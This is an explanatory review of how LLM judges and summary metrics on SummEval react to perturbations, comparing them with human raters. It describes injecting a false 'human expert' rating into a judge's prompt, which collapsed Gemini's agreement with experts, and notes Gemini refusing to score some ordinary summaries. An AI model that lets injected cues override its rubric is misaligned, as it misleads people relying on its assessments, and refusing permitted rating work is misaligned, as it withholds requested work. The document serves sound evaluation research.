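# How robust LLM judges and summary metrics are to injected perturbations, compared with human raters

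## How summaries are scored and what a perturbation test measures

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to shorten a document while keeping what matters in it. Two good summaries of one article can share few words, so there is no single correct summary to mark against, and researchers have long asked people to rate the output. Human rating is slow and costs money, so researchers also use automatic substitutes. A summary metric, such as ROUGE or BERTScore, is a formula or a smaller model that computes a score from the texts. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives instructions, a rating scale and the summary, and returns a score. Researchers usually validate either substitute by showing that its scores rise and fall with human ones. In a perturbation test, the researcher instead makes a deliberate change to the summary, the prompt or the surrounding information, and checks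 whether the score moves as it should.

### One summary, altered three ways

SummEval is the benchmark on which researchers most often compare automatic scores with human ones. One of its news articles concerns a soldier who fell over on duty in front of tourists. A short summary of it could read:

> A soldier of the Queen's Guard slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace on Thursday. Tourist David Meadwell filmed the fall.

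A researcher can change the name of the tourist who films the fall to David Marshall. She can change only the layout, putting each sentence on its own line, with blank lines between them and a few spaces of indentation. Or she can leave the summary alone and add a sentence to the rater's instructions saying that a human expert has already given this summary 1 out of 5.

The wrong name should lower the summary's score, because no David Marshall appears in the article and a rater who has the article can check. The new layout and the invented rating should not change the score. An expert's opinion is normally worth considering, so a careful rater who heard that an expert had given the summary a 1 might well reread it, but would then find nothing wrong and keep the original score. A rater fails the test by copying the expert's supposed score instead.

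These examples illustrate the three kinds of perturbation. A quality-lowering perturbation makes the summary worse, so the score on the affected criterion should fall. A quality-preserving perturbation does not change the summary's quality, so the score should stay the same. A misleading cue is false information presented alongside the text, and a sound rater should not simply accept it.

The logic of perturbation tests comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. A tester often does not know the correct output for a given input, but does know how the output should change, or not change, when the input changes in a certain way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this idea to language models with "invariance" tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and "directional expectation" tests, where it should move in a specific direction. This is useful for summarisation because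 we can tell that the version of the Queen's Guard summary with David Marshall in it deserves a lower score for factual accuracy without knowing whether the original deserves a 4 or a 5.

Later toolkits for testing LLM judges keep the division under other names. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "invariant" and "directional" perturbations. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) separates "consistency" tests from "discriminative" ones. Its layout test, which uses blank lines between paragraphs, clusters of extra spaces and indentation, is close to the one above.

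Quality-lowering perturbations come from simple rules or from another language model. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) uses 18 types. Fixed rules produce four (exchanging sentences, exchanging words, misspelling words and deleting sentences), and GPT-4 writes the other 14 from demonstrations and detailed instructions. Researchers can also make quality-preserving changes to the judge's instructions rather than to the summary. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) lists typing errors ("lPease" for "Please"), extra line breaks and near-synonyms ("evaluate" for "assess").

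In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed a method for creating the misleading cue on SummEval. They took the most common of the three expert ratings for a summary, or the highest if all three differed. When that rating was in the upper half of the scale, they told the judge, Google's Gemini, that a human expert had given the lowest possible score, and when it was in the lower half, the highest. All three experts gave one SummEval summary of the Queen's Guard story a 5 on every criterion, so this method would tell Gemini that an expert had given it a 1.

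Whether a change lowers quality depends on the criterion and has little to do with the size of the edit. Changing two words can turn a claim about some cases into a claim about all of them, while a thoroughly rewritten paragraph can keep its meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies a change by whether it alters the correct verdict on the criterion being judged. The wrong name, David Marshall, makes the summary less accurate but doesn't affect its grammar. A judge that lowers the grammar score because of it has also made a mistake, and a test with a single overall score would hide mistakes of this kind.

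### How SummEval works

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, drew 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with bullet-point highlights that people wrote to go with them. For each article they took summaries from 16 neural summarisation systems of the years 2017 to 2019, which makes 1,600 summaries. Some of the systems copy sentences out of the article and others compose their own. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary, 12,800 sets of ratings in all, and each set holds a score from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

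- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together. A coherent summary has a structure and builds from sentence to sentence, where an incoherent one is a heap of related facts.
- Consistency is factual agreement with the article. Every statement in the summary should follow from the source, and raters had instructions to penalise invented facts.
- Fluency is the quality of the sentences one by one: grammar, capitalisation, no missing parts, no formatting problems.
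- Relevance is the choice of content. The summary should hold the important information and only that, and raters were to penalise redundancy and excess.

The wrong name is a consistency error. The layout change is harmless for consistency, coherence and relevance, but the definition of fluency mentions formatting, so a strict rater could justifiably dock a point for stray spaces in the middle of a line. Researchers who assume that layout changes don't affect quality on any criterion will count that rater as unstable. Near-synonym swaps can cause a similar problem. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* replaces "consistent" with "coherent" in a prompt for a different benchmark. In a SummEval prompt, that swap would replace one criterion with another.

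Some details of the rating procedure affect any comparison with a machine. Raters saw each article with five summaries at a time, in random order. One of the five was always the reference summary, which is the human-written highlights joined into a paragraph. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and one had written a senior thesis on it. The crowdworkers' ratings diverge from the experts', and most later work uses only the experts' ratings.

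In a second round, each expert reviewed any score that differed by more than two points from another expert's when the other experts were within a point of each other. They could see the scores the others had given. Fabbri and colleagues encouraged them to stay critical, but acknowledge that this process could pull scores towards the first-round average. The expert ratings that researchers now use as the standard come from this second round, so they are better checked but less independent than three people's separate first impressions.

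### How a summary metric scores

Most summary metrics compare the summary with a reference. ROUGE, the oldest in common use, counts overlapping words or word sequences. Its simplest version is the share of reference words that also occur in the summary. Suppose the reference is "Guard slipped on manhole cover. David Meadwell filmed it." The summary above contains eight of these nine words (all but "it"), so it scores 8/9, or 0.89. Replacing "Meadwell" with "Marshall" in the summary lowers the count to seven and the score to 0.78.

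The same arithmetic also gives 0.78 if the summary keeps the right name but replaces "filmed" with "recorded". A lower score therefore doesn't show that the name is false, since a synonym can lower it just as much. If the reference leaves out the tourist, the false name doesn't change the recovered share at all.

BERTScore replaces exact matching with graded matching. It uses BERT, a language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word of the reference and computes the score from these similarities. A summary that says "recorded" where the reference says "filmed" therefore gets credit. Only measurement can show how much credit a summary gets when it replaces one surname with another.

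Other metrics work from the source article and need no reference. SummaQA blanks out names in the article and measures how well a question-answering model can fill the gaps from the summary. BLANC measures how much access to the summary helps a language model with a task on the article's text. SUPERT picks out the article's salient sentences, uses them in place of a reference, and measures how similar the summary is to them. FactCC is a classifier that predicts whether a summary is consistent with its source. All four at least have access to the text that contains the right name.

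A summary metric accepts only fixed kinds of text as input, so it cannot be given a misleading cue such as an expert's alleged opinion. It therefore passes this kind of perturbation test automatically, and the only comparison worth making is between LLM judges and human raters.

### How an LLM judge scores

An LLM judge works from a rubric, which states the criterion and the scale. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design for summaries. The prompt gives the task, which is to rate one summary of a news article on one criterion, and then defines that criterion. The definition of coherence is nearly word for word from SummEval. The model then writes its own list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. To produce the score, the model receives the prompt, the steps, the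 article and the summary, along with a form that has one blank for the score.

A bare whole number makes a coarse measurement. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. On some tasks one digit dominates, so that nearly everything gets a 3, and models tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many summaries tied. Their remedy uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one. Instead of taking the single most likely digit, they multiply each possible score by its probability and add up:

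score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

If the model puts a probability of 0.1 on 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, the score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

The choice between the weighted score and the most likely digit can change the result of a perturbation test. Suppose the wrong name is inserted and the probabilities shift to 0.3 on 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.1 on 5. The weighted score falls from 4.2 to 3.8. The score drop, defined as the original's score minus the perturbed version's score from the same rater, is 0.4. The most likely digit is 4 in both cases, so a researcher who records only that digit sees a drop of zero and concludes that the judge missed the error.

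Some companies don't let users see the probabilities. Liu and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's, so they estimated them by running the model 20 times with random sampling. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) averages ten samples for the same purpose. Sampling adds noise to the score. With 20 draws from the probabilities above, the average has a standard error of about 0.13, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.19, so the drop of 0.4 is only about twice its standard error.

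In Stureborg and colleagues' basic prompt, the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 10 and then a rationale. Because the model writes from left to right, the rationale cannot affect the number. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but has the judge compare the summary with a set of synthetic summaries, each representing one score level. The weights come from the probabilities that the judge answers "better", "worse" or "similar".

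An LLM judge on SummEval rarely does exactly what the human raters did. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) examines how three papers asked models to rate SummEval's fluency. One paper used the original definition with an added remark about "disfluency", another wrote its own, and the third gave none. The scales went up to 3, 5, 10 or 100 points. The human raters saw five summaries together, while the models scored one alone or chose between two.

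### Correlation and agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (perfectly together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). Pearson's correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores. Kendall's tau compares summaries two at a time. It is the share of pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Fabbri and colleagues average the scores for each system and correlate the averages, whereas Liu and colleagues correlate the scores of individual summaries. Correlation between individual summaries is more relevant to a perturbation test, which concerns individual texts.

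Agreement is stricter, since it requires the scores to be the same. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For ratings on a numerical scale, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave to the same item. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool, regardless of item or rater. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, agreement no better than random draws from the pool gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

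Suppose a human gives four summaries the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives the same four 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is always exactly one point lower. Correlation is a perfect 1. The observed disagreement is also 1, since every squared difference is 1. The pool of eight scores is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, and the average squared difference over its 28 possible pairs is 96/28, or 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. Other scores give quite different results:

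| Human scores | Judge scores | Correlation | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 | 0.71 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.86 | −0.40 |

In the middle row, the judge again scores every summary one point too low, but alpha falls sharply because the human scores now cover only two values and a one-point error is large relative to that spread. This problem can easily arise with SummEval, where human ratings of consistency are mostly 4 or 5, as Stureborg and colleagues point out. In the bottom row, alpha is negative even though the judge ranks the summaries exactly as the human does. A low alpha on its own therefore doesn't show whether a judge is harsh or erratic, and correlation can be high even when the judge is harsh.

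A constant difference in harshness between raters does not affect the score drop. If the wrong name lowers the human's score from 5 to 3 and the judge's from 4 to 2, both drop by two points, even though the judge scores each version one point lower. A perturbation test compares each rater with itself, which is a large part of what it adds to a table of correlations.

### Detections, false alarms and what they establish

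To turn score drops into rates, a researcher needs a rule for when a drop counts. The detection rate is the share of quality-lowering perturbations that a rater marks down or reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of quality-preserving perturbations, or of untouched texts, that the rater marks down or reports as faulty. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that gives every summary a 4 never raises a false alarm but detects nothing, and a judge that takes a point off every altered text detects all the errors but also penalises every change of layout. Chen and colleagues study two closely related quantities, the probability that a verdict holds under harmless changes and the probability that it changes under consequential ones, and prove that any value of one is compatible with any value of the other. They also show that an average of the two can be the same for a judge whose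 verdict never changes and a judge whose verdict always changes.

The threshold for counting a score change should be the same for harmless and harmful edits. In a demonstration of their tool on a ten-point scale, Hassell and colleagues count a one-point change as "no change" for harmless edits, but count any decrease as a detection for harmful ones. A judge that lowered its score by exactly one point after every edit would get perfect results on both. Their other precautions are sound, and several also apply to human raters. They run the judge repeatedly on the unaltered text to measure how much its score varies without any edit. They exclude texts that already have the lowest possible score, since those scores cannot fall further. They also use a separate model to check that each altered text has the property its label describes, because a "wrong name" that is actually a legitimate nickname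 would make a good rater look bad.

Papers in this literature describe the quality of a measurement in terms of reliability, validity and robustness, but they use these words in different ways. In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree. Validity is how far a score measures the quality that its users want to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues write that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. For example, a judge that always scores one point too low may be perfectly repeatable, but its scores are still wrong. Robustness is narrower than either reliability or validity, and means that a score stays the same under changes that should not matter.

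Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) brought this vocabulary from educational testing to the scoring of machine-written text in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. *LLJ Cards* (2026) applies it to LLM judges and counts their scores as valid when users can meaningfully interpret them in relation to a precisely defined concept. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" as the overall term, with validity and robustness to bias as components, and Dev and colleagues call all their perturbation tests reliability tests. A headline about "unreliable judges" can therefore mean that scores vary from run to run, that a blank line changes them, or that the judges miss errors.

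Alpha adds to the confusion because researchers use it for two purposes. They use it to measure reliability between two experts, and they also treat it as evidence of validity when they compare an LLM judge with an expert, assuming the expert is right.

Perturbation tests that make quality-preserving changes or add misleading cues measure robustness. Tests that lower quality measure whether the score responds to the quality in question, which is part of validity. A score can be robust without being valid, like Chen and colleagues' example of a thermometer stuck at one reading. Even a judge that does well on both kinds of test has been tested only on the changes someone chose to insert. Hassell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tool, noting that a judge that stays stable under every tested change may still be applying the wrong rubric. The same limit applies when human raters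 take the test.

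## The case that LLM judges can replace human raters

People take about ten hours to rate 100 summaries, while ChatGPT takes about two minutes and costs about two dollars, according to Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. Given these savings, an LLM judge only has to be about as good as the person it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) make this standard explicit in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which allows a researcher to use an LLM if its ratings are as good as another annotator's after accounting for the savings.

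Researchers who think LLM judges meet this standard take most of their evidence from SummEval. They point out that LLM scores follow expert ratings more closely than older metrics do, that LLM judges repeat their own scores more consistently than people agree with one another, and that LLM judges match the experts better than crowdworkers do.

### Correlation with the experts since 2023

G-Eval set the standard for LLM judges in 2023. Liu and colleagues compared its ranking of each news article's 16 summaries with the experts' ranking, then averaged the correlations across articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, Spearman's correlation was 0.58 for coherence, 0.51 for consistency, 0.51 for fluency and 0.55 for relevance. They report an overall average of 0.51, although the four figures average 0.54. ROUGE, which counts matching words, averaged 0.19. UniEval, a smaller model built for scoring text,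 averaged 0.47 and nearly matched G-Eval on coherence, so G-Eval's lead over the best specialised metric was much smaller than its lead over ROUGE.

Most of G-Eval's success came from using GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 instead, the average correlation fell to 0.40, while dropping the self-written evaluation steps or the weighting by probabilities lowered it by only about 0.01. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, also found that the self-written steps don't always help, and that ChatGPT's ratings correlate better with human ratings when it has to explain its own. *Check-Eval* (2024) raised the correlation on consistency from G-Eval's 0.51 to 0.61 by having the judge work from a checklist.

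Newer results are harder to compare with these. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on all 1,600 summaries. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. It reached 0.62 on coherence, 0.56 on consistency, 0.42 on fluency and 0.48 on relevance. These scores look similar to G-Eval's, but *SLMJury* pools all the summaries, so a judge also gets credit for correctly rating one article's summaries above another's. G-Eval's calculation ignores those differences between articles.

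*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measures agreement instead of correlation, comparing two open-weight judges with the median of the three experts. On coherence, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.52 for Gemma-3 and 0.56 for Qwen-3.5. For the other criteria, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, supply a human yardstick, the experts' agreement with each other:

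| Criterion | Gemma-3 with experts | Qwen-3.5 with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

On relevance, both judges agree with the experts more than the experts agree among themselves. This is about the best evidence SummEval offers for replacing human raters, though the comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The judges benefit because the median of three experts is steadier than any one expert's score, but the experts also benefit from having seen each other's scores before revising their own.

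The negative values for fluency may reflect harsh scoring rather than bad ranking, since the experts gave 93% of summaries a 4 or 5. Phi-4's correlation of 0.42 on the same criterion also supports this explanation. Even so, a researcher can't substitute a harsh judge's scores for the experts' scores.

Nobody seems to have published SummEval scores for the current frontier models. Recent studies mostly use open-weight judges, because researchers can run them locally and others can repeat the experiment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tests 17 of them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) comes closest to a frontier result. It compares GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi judges with crowd annotators and finds Kendall's tau between 0.61 and 0.78. These figures are high, but the texts and raters differ from SummEval's, and the judges ranked several summaries side by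 side. A frontier score on SummEval would also need careful interpretation, because the benchmark has been public since 2020 and, as Calderon and colleagues warn, its ratings may be in the models' training data.

### A test for replacing an expert

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that gives a yes or no answer on whether an LLM can replace human raters, because a researcher can't decide that from a correlation of 0.5. They set aside one expert and check, for each summary, whether the LLM or that expert comes closer to the remaining experts' scores. Suppose the experts give a summary 5, 5 and 4, and the LLM gives it 4. With the third expert set aside, the LLM and that expert are equally far from the remaining scores, and the tie counts for both.

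Over many summaries, this gives one success rate for the LLM and one for the expert. The LLM beats the expert if its rate is significantly higher than the expert's rate minus an allowance, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 for experts because experts are expensive. They repeat the procedure for each of the other experts, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of the experts. Because of the allowance, an LLM can pass even if it rates somewhat worse than the experts it replaces.

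Calderon and colleagues ran the test on SummEval with six models, from GPT-4o down to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. With instructions alone, none beat a single expert. When the prompt also contained four summaries with human ratings, two models passed. GPT-4o-mini beat 77% of the experts on average over repeated samples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%. The researchers think the examples helped by bringing the spread of the models' scores closer to that of the human scores. With a stricter allowance of 0.1, their best judge failed however many summaries they used. By criterion, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

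Closeness to the experts can be a misleading measure of a judge. Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings, against 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet Mistral had the highest average success rate of the six, 0.62 against GPT-4o's 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the imbalance of the ratings. When most ratings are 4s and 5s, a judge that gives everything a high score will usually be close to the experts' ratings, but it would also miss every error.

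### Better than crowdworkers

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by looking at the bad summaries separately. They called a summary unacceptable on a criterion if SummEval's three experts, whom they describe as developers of summarisation systems, rated it from 1 to 3. They then checked how well crowdworkers and nine LLMs identified these summaries. Precision is the share of the summaries a rater flagged that the experts found unacceptable, and recall is the share of the unacceptable summaries that the rater flagged.

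| Criterion | Unacceptable to experts | Crowdworkers: precision | Crowdworkers: recall | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Consistency | 10% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Fluency | 7% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Relevance | 21% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

GPT-4 does better in every cell, and Li and colleagues conclude that using crowdworkers to approximate the developers' ratings isn't worth the effort. But the crowdworkers are a very weak baseline. Their precision on consistency was 0.08, while a rater who flagged summaries at random would get about 0.10, the share of unacceptable summaries. Either they paid little attention or they interpreted the criteria differently, and the ratings of SummEval's experts don't predict theirs either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) finds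 that the same judge correlates 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

Not every LLM does better than the crowdworkers. Li and colleagues also computed F1, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over the acceptable and unacceptable summaries. Mistral 8x7B averages 0.49 over the four criteria, the same as the crowdworkers, although the paper claims that any LLM does better overall than the crowd. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B average about 0.7.

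GPT-4 is still a poor substitute for the experts. It misses half of the incoherent summaries, and even on consistency, its best criterion, it misses three in ten unacceptable summaries. A developer who wanted to find all the bad summaries would therefore also have to read the ones GPT-4 didn't flag. More than half of the summaries it flags for poor relevance are acceptable to the experts.

Some of the disagreements came from expert mistakes. When Li and colleagues read through the disputed fluency cases, 5% were summaries with spelling errors that the models had flagged and the experts had accepted. In other cases, the models wrongly lowered a summary's coherence or fluency score because the summary contradicted the article. Neither the experts nor the crowdworkers did this.

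### Agreement across repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1) three times each with the same prompts and settings. On SummEval, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-trained judges' scores for coherence and consistency agreed closely across runs, and in general each judge's scores agreed more across runs than human raters' scores agreed with each other. Fluency was the exception, with low agreement across runs for all three judges.

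This comparison favors the judges because it sets an LLM judge's agreement with itself against different experts' agreement with one another. Two experts can each be consistent and still disagree because they weigh relevance differently. A matching human figure would require the same expert to rate the same summaries twice. SummEval contains no such ratings, and Haldar and Hockenmaier urge researchers to collect them.

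Even if LLM judges were steadier than people, that would not make them accurate, as another experiment by Haldar and Hockenmaier shows. They tested judges on SummaC, a collection of summaries labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source, and turned off random sampling so that each judge always gave the same answer when it rated the same summary again. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

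| Judge | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy, average single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the last column as a loss of performance. The losses are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, so a safer conclusion is that perfect repeatability did not improve performance. Taking the majority of three varying answers raised performance by one to two and a half points. However, the most consistent of the three judges is also the most accurate, so a better model may improve both consistency and accuracy.

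On SummEval, the highest agreement between one of these judges and the experts was 0.73, on consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier consider this too low for the judge to replace an expert, since the usual threshold is 0.8. The experts' own agreement on consistency is 0.798, so by the same rule they could not replace each other either. The experts as a group also agreed much less before they conferred, with interval kappa, a related measure, rising from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Defenders of LLM judges can fairly say that critics are comparing a model's initial ratings with ratings that the experts revised after conferring.

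### Panels and debates

If taking the majority of three runs helps, a panel of different models might help more. The three strongest judges in Li and colleagues' study were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Averaging their scores raised F1 on coherence from 0.74 for the best single model to 0.76, and on consistency from 0.82 to 0.84. A panel of three weaker models did worse than its best member on coherence, at 0.63 against 0.70. Panels of more than three models brought almost no further gain. The gains are small, and Li and colleagues picked the strong models by their results on the same summaries, so the gains might not hold on a new benchmark.

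Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, also had three open models score SummEval independently and took the majority vote. Kendall's tau with the human ratings was 0.84 for accuracy, 0.76 for coverage and 0.57 for coherence. These figures are evidently not comparable with G-Eval's average tau of 0.42, because *LLM-ReSum* also reports a tau of up to 0.55 for one version of ROUGE that gets 0.13 in Liu and colleagues' table. Nguyen and colleagues may have calculated correlations between system averages, which are usually much higher.

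Letting the judges talk to each other can do harm. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had two copies of a model rate 700 SummEval summaries. One copy had instructions to be strict and the other to be lenient. Each saw the other's score and reasons and could revise its own over four further rounds, and the final score was the average of the two. Averaged over six models, the results were:

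| Set-up | Mean score | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 4.29 | – |
| Single judge | 3.94 | 0.46 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 3.83 | 0.41 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.96 | 0.45 |
| Single strict judge | 3.67 | 0.45 |

The debate pushed scores further below the human ones and made the ranking worse. The strict role caused this, since two neutral judges scored about the same as one, and the lenient partner failed to balance it. Song and colleagues show that giving a judge a strict role can lower its scores by a quarter of a point, even though the ordinary single judge's prompt already called it a strict and consistent evaluator. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores without adjustment. The result doesn't show that panels in general are harsh, and it doesn't conflict with the gains from independent voting.

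### Other tasks and better summaries

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) looked beyond SummEval in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, testing 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.82, for steps in solutions to maths problems, to 0.17, for certain Chinese–English translations. On some conversation-safety labels, it agreed with people less than would be expected by chance.

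The same study partly supports replacement. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single human rater's scores correlate with the combined human ratings. For generated recipes, the single rater's correlation was 0.65 and GPT-4o's was 0.78. On NewsRoom, another set of news summaries, GPT-4o's 0.59 was close to the human 0.62. On SummEval, however, GPT-4o got only 0.35, well below the 0.51 that Liu and colleagues report for the older GPT-4, while the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B got 0.54. The prompt and the way of calculating the correlation can evidently matter as much as the model. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings for each new task, which means keeping some human raters.

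LLM judges may be least reliable on the best systems, where researchers now need them most. For each of 12 SummEval systems, Shen and colleagues computed the average human score and the correlation between the LLM's scores and the human scores on that system's 100 summaries. They then correlated these two values across the systems. A judge that works equally well on good and bad systems should get a result near 0. GPT-4 got −0.96 on relevance and −0.84 on fluency, which means its scores followed the human ratings less closely as the systems got better.

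They found the same weakness when they asked which of two systems was better. ChatGPT agreed with the human ratings on about 89% of all 66 pairs, averaged over the four criteria, but on 64% of the 11 pairs with the closest human scores. The best of the older metrics did just as well on those 11 pairs.

Part of the decline probably comes from the ratings rather than the judge. If the experts give nearly all of a system's summaries a 5, the ratings hardly vary, and the correlation falls even if the judge hasn't got worse. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample of 12 systems is small. But this explanation doesn't help someone who wants to use an LLM judge on current summaries, because it means that results on SummEval's older summaries can't show whether the judge can tell good summaries apart. *References Matter* (2025) finds that automatic metrics also follow human ratings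 less closely on LLM-written text, and *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) finds that no single judge is best on all criteria for LLM-written summaries.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave higher average scores to GPT-3.5's summaries than to those of professional writers, even for the pairs in which people preferred the writer's version. They suspected that GPT-4 might judge summaries by the same criteria GPT-3.5 used to write them. They also noted that people barely agreed on these comparisons, with an alpha of 0.07, so the human ratings are an unreliable standard here.

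### What replacement predicts for perturbation tests

If LLM judges measure what the experts measure, they should lower the consistency score when David Meadwell becomes David Marshall in the Queen's Guard summary, and leave the other scores unchanged. Over many such edits, they should detect at least as many as experts with a similar false-alarm rate, and far more than crowdworkers. Older metrics should do worse than LLM judges. Changing the layout should change a judge's score no more than rerunning the judge would.

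The correlation studies also suggest where these predictions are most likely to fail. GPT-4 found 71% of the summaries that the experts rated 3 or lower for consistency. A single wrong name in an otherwise excellent summary might lower its rating by only a point, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that judges follow human ratings least closely among excellent summaries. Fluency should be the weakest criterion. Since the models in Li and colleagues' study sometimes marked down coherence or fluency for a factual error, a wrong name may well lower those scores too, though it shouldn't affect them.

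No correlation study on SummEval includes a misleading cue, so supporters of replacement have to assume that a judge will follow its rubric whatever else the prompt contains. Laddha and colleagues found some support for this when they gave their best small judges six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. But those judges were checking answers against a known correct one. SummEval has no correct answer to check against, and when Song and colleagues used a strict role there, the scores fell.

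## The case that LLM scores are too easily moved

Critics of LLM judges argue that a score measures a summary's quality only if it changes when the summary gets better or worse and stays the same otherwise. A judge that lowers its score because of a blank line, a synonym in its instructions or an invented rating is responding to something other than the summary's quality. The correlation studies can't detect this because they mostly test judges on clean text, with one prompt and no false information.

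Requiring that scores never respond to irrelevant changes is too strict, because every instrument responds to them a little, as do human raters. The importance of a shift depends on its size relative to the judge's ordinary variation between runs, and on which texts it affects. A prompt that lowers every score by half a point leaves the ranking of summaries intact, but a cue attached to only some of the summaries can change it.

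### A false expert rating

The largest shifts on SummEval came when Chaudhary and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1 a false rating and attributed it to a human expert. They first asked for a score and a justification using four styles of prompt. One named the criterion without defining it, one gave a definition paraphrased from SummEval, one added two rated examples to that definition, and one added the line "Let's think step-by-step". They then inserted the false rating into the prompt that gave only the definition. Gemini refused to rate 80 of the 1,600 summaries even with its safety filters off, leaving 1,520.

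The false rating was at the opposite end of the scale from the experts' ratings. If the experts rated a summary's coherence 4, 4 and 5, the researchers told Gemini that an expert had given it a 1. If the experts rated it 2, 2 and 3, the false rating would be a 5. The rule counted even a 3 as high, so the false rating was usually a 1.

| Criterion | Alpha without false rating | Alpha with false rating | Scores unchanged |
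|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.29 | −0.49 | 5% |
| Consistency | −0.15 | −0.41 | 31% |
| Fluency | −0.48 | −0.86 | 6% |
| Relevance | 0.37 | −0.56 | 3% |

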